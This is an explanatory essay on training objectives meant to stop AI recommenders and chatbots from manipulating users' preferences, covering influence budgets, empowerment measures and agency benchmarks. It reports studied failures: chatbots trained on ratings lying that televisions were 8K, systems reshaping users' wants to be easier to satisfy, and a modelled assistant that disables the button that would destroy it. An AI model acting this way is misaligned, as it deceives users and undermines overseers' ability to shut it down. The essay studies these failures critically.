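Ordinary training favours the feud. Path-specific training favours the recipe, because it calculates tomorrow's clicks as if Martin had developed in the default way. But if he had a 65% chance of clicking on the feud today, path-specific training would favour the feud too, by 1.15 to 1.10. He would then become keener on chess as a side effect, even though the training doesn't reward the system for changing him.

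Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this leak. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves despite many influences. Tastes may be less stable. In the model that Jiang and colleagues studied, a recommender that only served people's current favourites still pushed their interests further and further from where they started.

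The method also has the system maximize a quantity that no experiment can measure for effects more than one step ahead. Measuring it would require Martin to see the feud and then develop as if he hadn't. Developers would have to rely on a model of how people change, and it would have the same weaknesses as the one Carroll and colleagues trained.

### Eight answers to the question of who judges

All these methods depend on a choice, usually unstated, about which version of a person the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) described eight possible objectives and looked for cases in which each goes wrong.

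| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change is acceptable if the person who results from it approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old wants, or push people into lives they come to hate |
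| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It can't aim higher than that person would have, and can still push people off course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their wants unchanged | Very few actions may qualify |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | It allows clickbait and gives up long-term benefits |
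| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | One objecting version can rule out everything except doing nothing |

The first three objectives differ in the case of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Real-time and final reward both favour soothing her worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt. Initial reward makes the assistant keep refusing, as she asked, but it would do so even if her health recovered and she had thought carefully about changing the rule.

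Asking people for their preferences again from time to time doesn't reliably solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system has already locked in someone's preferences, that person may just confirm them. If Bob the conspiracy theorist were asked every year, he would say each time that he wanted more conspiracy theories.

Initial reward can give an assistant reason to change a person, even though it doesn't count the person's later wants. The researchers show this with the case of the reluctant poet, adapted from Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate every later step at −10. An assistant that serves the initial Derek's wants will still talk him into poetry and keep him there.

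The natural shifts objective has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on dreaming about poetry. It therefore scores the poet's life by the dream of a Derek who never had to live it. The mixture of scores from 2022 doesn't necessarily protect him either. If the ambitious Derek values each step of the poet's life at +10, the two scores based on his ambition add up to +20, and his actual misery subtracts only 10, which leaves a total of +10.

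Carroll and colleagues' point is that an objective chosen to leave people's wants alone has produced an assistant that changes those wants. This holds even if Derek's assistant did the right thing, as some readers will think it did, since people do sacrifice happiness for art.

The privileged objective could handle any one of these cases if somebody chose the right judge, perhaps Alice as she would be with full information and a clear head. But people who disagree about Alice would also disagree about which judge to choose. Better data about her wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Carroll and colleagues already assumed that the system knows exactly what each version of a person wants.

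### Why the safest rule often permits only inaction

ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, combines Pareto efficiency with what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ), for every θ

where θ is any state of mind the person could reach and EU(π; θ) is the total value that a person in that state expects from the policy. In other words, no version of the person may end up worse off by their own standards than if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system then picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

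Suppose one version of Martin wants company and another wants quiet. A taxi to the choir is worth +5 to the first and −2 to the second, while a long evening of videos is worth −3 and +4. Each version vetoes the other's favourite. The system may still fix the subtitles on his films, which is worth +1 to both.

The rule applies to totals, so a bundle of actions can pass even when each action alone would fail. The taxi one evening and the videos the next add up to +2 for each version. This makes the rule somewhat less restrictive than it looks, but bundling works only when the versions care about different things, and in Bob's case they disagree about the same thing. The original Bob loses 100 points whenever the system shows him a conspiracy theory, and no other available action can make up for it, so only doing nothing passes.

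Agreement is harder to reach because the rule gives a veto to every state of mind that some policy could produce, including states nobody would want to produce. If a system could turn Bob into someone who detests fact-checks, that imaginary Bob may be able to block a fact-check that the real Bob would welcome. The rule is therefore likely to permit less help from systems that have more ways to change people.

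Carroll and colleagues accept the criticism, and add that if no action a system can take is unambiguously good, its developers should think about whether to build it. That response is fair for a video feed but less convincing for a medical assistant, because doing nothing also harms people.

A recommender can still be useful if it stays silent some of the time. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated 250 people choosing where to go after work. Without recommendations, the average trip was worth 0.052 on their scale, after subtracting the cost of travel. An ordinary recommender raised that to 0.089. A recommender that withheld suggestions the traveller seemed likely to regret raised it to 0.242, even though it stayed silent on 45% of occasions. With much stricter limits, the benefit shrank because travellers fell back on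 their own choices. The simulation concerns bad trips and doesn't score changes in what people want.

### Asking people afterwards

Letting people judge a system's advice after seeing how it turned out avoids some of this caution. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this approach with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and which courses to take. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and that a chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the outcome.

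In the shopping test, a simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot could see a table of the products' true features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. The score was −1 if the customer bought something that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

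When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of the purchases fell, until customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

The alternative, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A second language model simulates what happens after the customer decides, so the rating reflects that the television has arrived and isn't 8K. With this change, satisfaction and true value rose together. The models that rated the chatbots and simulated the outcomes were far from perfect, but the chatbot still can't improve the simulated delivery by exaggerating, because the delivery doesn't depend on the sales talk. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which real people made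 better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained with hindsight simulation.

This is a good remedy for false promises. It would probably also help with some of the flattery that misled users in earlier experiments, because a person who has sent an angry message and seen the reply knows more about whether sending it was wise.

But the method treats the customer's wants as fixed. That is reasonable for televisions, because the chatbot can't change the resolution and the customer wanted 8K all along. Suppose instead that a chatbot tells Martin his friend is selfish, and he ends the friendship. Over the next six months, it keeps telling him he is better off. When someone asks him to rate the original advice, he gives it a 9. He has seen the consequences and may be sincere, but the chatbot helped shape the views he is using to judge its advice. Waiting longer to ask him wouldn't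 fix this, because the chatbot would have more time to influence him.

This is again the final reward objective, which has the worst record on influence of the eight objectives. In Bob's case, final reward favours converting him even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob judges the conversion. Real-time reward favours converting him only if there are at least three steps.

A training objective could combine later knowledge with earlier standards by showing the outcome to a simulation of Martin as he was before the advice and asking it for a rating. This rating would estimate u(c₁; p₀), which is missing from the data on his evenings. Liang and colleagues' formulas, which use fixed preferences, suggest this approach. It would need a trustworthy model of the earlier Martin, which nobody has built, and it would treat Derek the poet no better than initial reward does. However, it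 would stop a system from earning credit by changing the standards Martin uses to judge it.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran, who argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable, propose to limit its size. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over possible futures, and d is some measure of distance. The system may do whatever best serves the person's estimated wellbeing, as long as

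Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is the total influence budget and δ is the most the system may use at any one time.

Suppose Martin's wish for company would have stayed at 6 out of 10 without a companion app, but the app lowers it by half a point each month. The gap is 0.5 after one month and 3 after six. The running total of the monthly gaps is 7.5 after five months and 10.5 after six, so a budget of 10 runs out in the sixth month. A cap of 2 on δ stops the app in the fifth month, when the gap reaches 2.5.

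Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it caps how far Martin may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly he got there. A lasting change also counts toward the total in every later month, so a change in January uses much more of the budget than the same change in December. A system with a fixed end date could therefore hold back its influence until near the end.

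Averaging can also hide influence on individuals. If an app makes half of its users much more sociable and the other half much less, their average preference may not change, so the measured influence would be zero. A recommender that pushed people toward opposite political extremes could go undetected for the same reason. Measuring each person's distance before averaging would fix this, but it would also count ordinary variation between people as influence.

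The proposal is still untested. Kanwal and Tran call it a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure distance, how large the budget should be, and what to use as the baseline. A company would also have to estimate θₜ, because nobody observes it directly.

The influence budget is most promising as a supplement to another proposed constraint, which requires that people looking back from the end don't reject the course their lives took. A system could satisfy that constraint by shaping the person who looks back. The budget limits how far it could do this, and the person's later judgment could catch harm that fits within the budget.

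### Teaching and therapy

A training objective that penalizes changing a person has to account for teaching and therapy. A good literature course changes what students want to read, and a therapist who left every preference intact would have failed. If the objective treats these changes as damage, it will train tutors not to teach.

The charge is true of some of the eight objectives. A therapy chatbot trained under the constrained objective couldn't do anything that changed how a client's wants would develop. The natural shifts reward would score the chatbot's work by the standards the client would have reached without it, and the chatbot might never help him form better ones. Carroll and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, since influencing people may be the main reason to use educational and therapeutic systems.

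This objection is weaker against a penalty based on the person's initial judgement. Someone who signs up for a Spanish course wants to become a person who reads Spanish novels, so the change scores well by the standards they began with. The same goes for a lonely man who asks for help with his fear of rejection. Such a penalty is largest for changes that the person neither asked for nor would have welcomed, which is roughly what most people would want.

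The choice of baseline can help too. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. A tutoring program would then use its budget only to the extent that it changed students differently than a good teacher would. They add that no intervention can be a plainly wrong baseline, as with addiction, where leaving people's preferences to develop undisturbed may take away their ability to choose.

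They also treat mistaken beliefs separately from preferences. Under one of their constraints, a system mustn't increase people's factual errors on matters that shape what they want, and it may try to reduce those errors where the evidence is good. Much of the therapy that works for loneliness would count as reducing such errors. If Martin wrongly believes that his friend finds him dull, correcting him may change what he wants to do on Tuesdays, even though nobody set out to change his wants.

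Some good changes pass none of these tests. A child who hates her first violin lesson didn't ask for it, has no false belief to correct, and might never have taken up music on her own. With human teachers, parents and schools have to decide that she should go, and other people can ask them to defend that decision. A developer who wants a system to change people for their own good could accept similar accountability by stating the intended change in advance and letting the learner or a parent refuse it. This would be easy for the developer of a language tutor, but the developer of a video feed would have to tell Martin that the feed was meant to make him lose interest in singing.

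## Training objectives that reward preserving choice

A penalty for changing Martin requires an estimate of what some version of him wants. A developer could avoid making that estimate by rewarding a system for how much Martin can still do, whether or not he wants to do it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure, called empowerment, in 2005.

### Choice in bits

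Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the situation that follows. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it in essentially this way:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over every p(A | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the person's present situation, A is a sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, and S′ is the situation at the end of them. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. H(S′ | s) is an observer's uncertainty about where the person will end up, and H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. I is the difference between the two, and it measures how much the person's actions determine the outcome. p(A | s) is a trial mix of actions, and "max" means using the mix that makes I largest, though the person never has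 to behave that way.

Suppose Martin, a nursing home resident, can reliably walk from his bedroom to any of four rooms. If he chooses each equally often, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about his choice and has none left after seeing where he goes. His empowerment is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If the home locks two of the doors, his empowerment falls to log₂(2) = 1 bit, even if staff record in the night log that he is calmer.

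The measure also covers restrictions other than locks. If all four doors are open but staff steer Martin back to his chair half the time, he again has 1 bit. If a carer wheels him to a random room every hour, he gets plenty of variety but has 0 bits, because nothing he does affects where he goes.

### Adding choice to a satisfaction score

Du and colleagues add empowerment to whatever reward a system already has:

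total reward = original reward + c × empowerment

The weight c sets how many points of the original reward one bit is worth. Suppose a system controls the doors in Martin's nursing home and its original reward is his calm, scored out of 10. It can lock two of the four rooms, leave all four open, or open eight, including the boiler room and a steep staircase.

| What the system does | Calm | Bits | Total at c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
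|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves two rooms open | 7 | 1 | **7** | **7.5** | 9 | 11 |
| Leaves four rooms open | 6 | 2 | 6 | 7 | **10** | 14 |
| Opens eight rooms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | **15** |

The system locks two doors if the weight on empowerment is below 1 and leaves four rooms open if it is between 1 and 3. Empowerment therefore reverses the original decision to lock the doors only if its weight is large enough, but a weight above 3 creates a new problem because the system then opens the boiler room. The mathematics does not determine how much calm one bit of empowerment should be worth.

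Instead of using a weight, a developer could require that the person's power never fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention this option but warn it may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if Martin's knees get worse, his power may fall whatever the system does.

### From moving blocks to finishing code

Du and colleagues first tested empowerment on a simulated person trying to reach a square on a grid. An assistant could move the heavy blocks in the way but didn't know which square the person wanted. When blocks surrounded the person, an assistant that guessed the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the right one was among them. If it wasn't, the assistant succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded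 every time, but the person needed about twice as many steps as with a correct guess.

The researchers then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could alter the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Empowerment took too long to compute during a live game, so as a rough substitute the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for this variation. Players also found parts of the game easier with the second copilot, but they didn't report significantly more control after a correction for the number of questions.

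The weight mattered here too. When the researchers set it too high, the copilot overrode the player, who was trying to land, and hovered because a hovering spacecraft can still go almost anywhere.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random simulations with a learned estimate. One model learns to predict the future from the person's latest action, and another learns to predict it without that information. The assistant's reward is based on how much the two predictions differ, since a larger difference means the action matters more. The paper calls this effective empowerment, because it uses the actions a person tends to take instead of the best possible mix of actions.

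This method worked in harder environments. On grids with more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while an assistant using the learned estimate did much better. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, that assistant and its partner scored 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for AvE. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players, and no real people took part.

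*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To build the training examples, the researchers use a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation is, then keep the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.30, the first three together have a probability of 0.83 and all four have 0.25. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

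Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they preferred the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some of its appeal may have come from interrupting less, which other methods might also achieve.

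Both user studies gave people a fixed goal, either to land a spacecraft or to pass a set of programming tests. They show that rewarding something like empowerment can produce useful help, but because nobody's goal could change, they don't show that it would stop a system from changing what people want.

### Options, attention and deliberation

Heitzig and Potham propose a third version of the measure, based on goals:

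power = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over every goal g the person might have

C(g) is roughly the probability that the person would achieve g if they had that goal, discounted for delay. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂(k) bits, as before. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options, so two goals the person is certain to achieve count for more than four with a 50% chance each.

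The three versions respond differently when Martin's life narrows. Suppose at first he splits his evenings equally among choir, the chess club, his friend's house and home, which gives 2 bits under every version. In the table, he divides his evenings equally among the places he still goes.

| What changes | Largest possible empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
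| The choir closes | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| He mutes the choir's messages and stops going, and would find a rehearsal only one time in five if he tried | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| He loses interest in the choir, which would still have him | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| He comes to prefer his feed and stays in every evening | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three measures fall when Martin loses an option. The original measure doesn't fall when he stops noticing an option he still has, because he could always unmute the messages. The goal-based measure does fall in that case, if the system accurately models what he would overlook.

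Effective empowerment has the apparent advantage of falling furthest when the feed takes over Martin's evenings, but it would also be 0 if he loved the choir so much that he went every night. Once he never goes out, a system that maximizes effective empowerment has no immediate reason to keep his place in the choir open, because the measure is 0 whether or not the choir would take him back.

Deliberation is harder still. If Martin asks a chatbot every evening where to go and always does what it suggests, his largest possible empowerment is still 2 bits, because he could ignore the advice. The other versions reflect his obedience only if the system tracks how readily he obeys, and his readiness may change as he uses it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-release test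 showing that no single answer can do much harm may therefore be out of date after a few months of use.

Rewarding people's power could encourage deception. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them achieve their goals. For example, it might falsely tell Martin that an estranged friend longs to make up, and tell the friend the same about Martin. They might then meet and be glad they did, but both would have decided to meet because of a false belief.

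The measures can also count options that nobody wants. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, opening a door adds nothing if the person can't fit through it or if another open door already leads to the same place. But their measure would still count a door to the boiler room as much as a door to the garden, even if the person only wants to go to the garden. Myers and colleagues prove that more empowerment raises the minimum average benefit to people, but their proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible situations.

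Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could give more weight to goals it believes the person has. This would solve the boiler room problem, but if the weights followed Martin's changing wants, the system could again gain by steering him toward wants that are easier to satisfy.

### Testing chatbots on how they treat decisions

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a chatbot leaves people to think and decide for themselves. It uses 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. A language model scored each reply by deducting points for specific faults. The table shows the average score across 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

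| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial fact that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the chatbot to make it | 39% |
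| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |

Overall scores ranged from 18% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which narrowly beat models released almost a year later. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the two Claude 4 models scored 13% and 24%. General progress in AI didn't improve all these behaviours together.

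Sturgeon and colleagues suspect some tension between supporting people's agency and training models to follow instructions. They tested nine models from 2026 on a smaller set of requests with different standing instructions. Telling a model to be helpful, accurate and respectful changed its average score by less than four points. Every model scored highest when told to support the user's autonomy and lowest when told to carry out requests directly and efficiently, and the two scores differed by 7 to 21 points. Part of this gap comes from models doing as they were told, because the autonomy instruction named three of the tested behaviours. General helpfulness seems neither to produce support for agency nor to prevent it, but emphasizing quick compliance reduces it.

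With no standing instructions, two Claude models scored 71% and 73%, while the other seven models scored between 31% and 44%. So a developer can apparently do much better than most do. The benchmark can't show whether users benefit, because it scores single replies and doesn't follow anyone afterwards. The scoring is also partly a matter of opinion. The 468 people who rated some of the same replies agreed with one another less than the automated scorer agreed with their average rating.

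A much larger benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 44%. On learning, the figures were 46% and 16%. In one conversation, a user was choosing between two jobs and the chatbot began by recommending one. The simulated users had instructions to keep pushing for bad behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

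*ComBodied Agents* (2026) argues that no single score can capture how well a system preserves agency. It recommends tracking people's control over decisions, their own skills, their reliance on the system and their relationships with others, and asking whether people become more or less capable over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could also check in with users occasionally, as friends do. Measures like these would cover more of what matters for attention and deliberation than a count of bits, but they would be slower and more expensive to collect.

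### Too many options, and the right not to choose

A system that maximizes the original form of empowerment would offer Martin as many films as possible, and long lists do sometimes make people unhappy. Heitzig and Potham's version avoids this by allowing for mistakes. As a list gets longer, a person is more likely to choose something other than what they wanted, and beyond some point this outweighs the extra options. In their simplest model, the best length is about

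k = e^β − 1

where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 2, the best list has about six items, and if β is 3, it has about 19.

This deals with mistakes but not with effort or regret. It also tolerates a surprisingly high rate of mistakes. With six items and a β of 2, the person gets what they wanted only 60% of the time. Most people would probably prefer a shorter list, or a better way to search a long one.

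A person may also want to hand over a decision. HumanAgencyBench marks a chatbot down for making a big decision for a user, even when the user says that having to choose is stressful. This penalty seems right for a decision about whether to leave a marriage, but someone with two equally good job offers may reasonably want a tiebreaker. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer low-scoring assistants, and warn developers against treating the benchmark as a score to maximize.

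The goal-based measure is more favorable to delegation, because a person has more power if a system reliably does what they ask. Heitzig and Potham's system would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it would ask once. However, in their model, the system usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. A companion app built this way might let Martin take a week off but make it hard to delete his account.

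Many of the best things people do reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places. An assistant that discouraged them from having the child would be absurd, even if it correctly calculated that they would have fewer options. Locking a phone for the evening raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Part of the answer is to measure options before the decision. In the morning, the ability to lock his phone gives Martin another option, and a system that refused to lock it would leave him with less control. By the evening, though, the same system could raise his empowerment by unlocking the phone, so its developer would also have to make it keep the phone locked as promised.

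### Power over other people

Helping one person do more can limit what others can do. If Martin's assistant books the nursing home's minibus for him every afternoon, his neighbours have fewer places they can go.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested assistants that maximize a user's empowerment in 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, an assistant and a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. Sometimes the assistant occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach. Other times it left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because moving the box wouldn't have helped the user.

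Assistants that guessed and pursued the user's goal did at least as much harm as those that maximized the user's empowerment, reducing the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96% of the worlds. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, pursuing the guessed goal caused harm in 96% of worlds, while maximizing the user's empowerment did so in 27%. The objection is serious, but it applies to personal assistants in general, and rewarding empowerment may be one of the less harmful objectives.

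Yang and colleagues also rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 worlds where the bystander had previously lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result, and somebody has to decide how much of that loss to accept.

Heitzig and Potham would give extra protection to whoever has least power. With this protection set moderately strong, leaving one resident with one room instead of two can't be justified by giving three neighbours in the same position free use of the whole building. They accept that this may seem extreme and defend it as a kind of minimum individual right.

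### Counting outside a grid

Yang and colleagues used worlds of 25 squares and looked only three steps ahead. No one can compute empowerment exactly for a person's life because the number of possible futures grows too quickly, so the tests with video games and code relied on estimates or substitutes. Ellis and colleagues call theirs a rough approximation. Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only simple cases by hand and leave methods for larger ones to later work.

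Before any training starts, a developer has to decide which futures count as different, and better computation wouldn't settle that. If every video is a separate outcome, a feed with a million of them gives Martin about 20 bits, while his choir, chess club, friend and living room give him 2. By that count, a company could close the choir, add another million videos and report that he had gained power. If all evenings of video count as one outcome, the feed adds almost nothing. A company that sells video has an obvious reason to count each video separately.

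The problem is easier when people can agree on a short list of options. Without modeling Martin's mind, a nursing home could record which doors he can open, whether he can get outside without asking, and how often staff turn him back.
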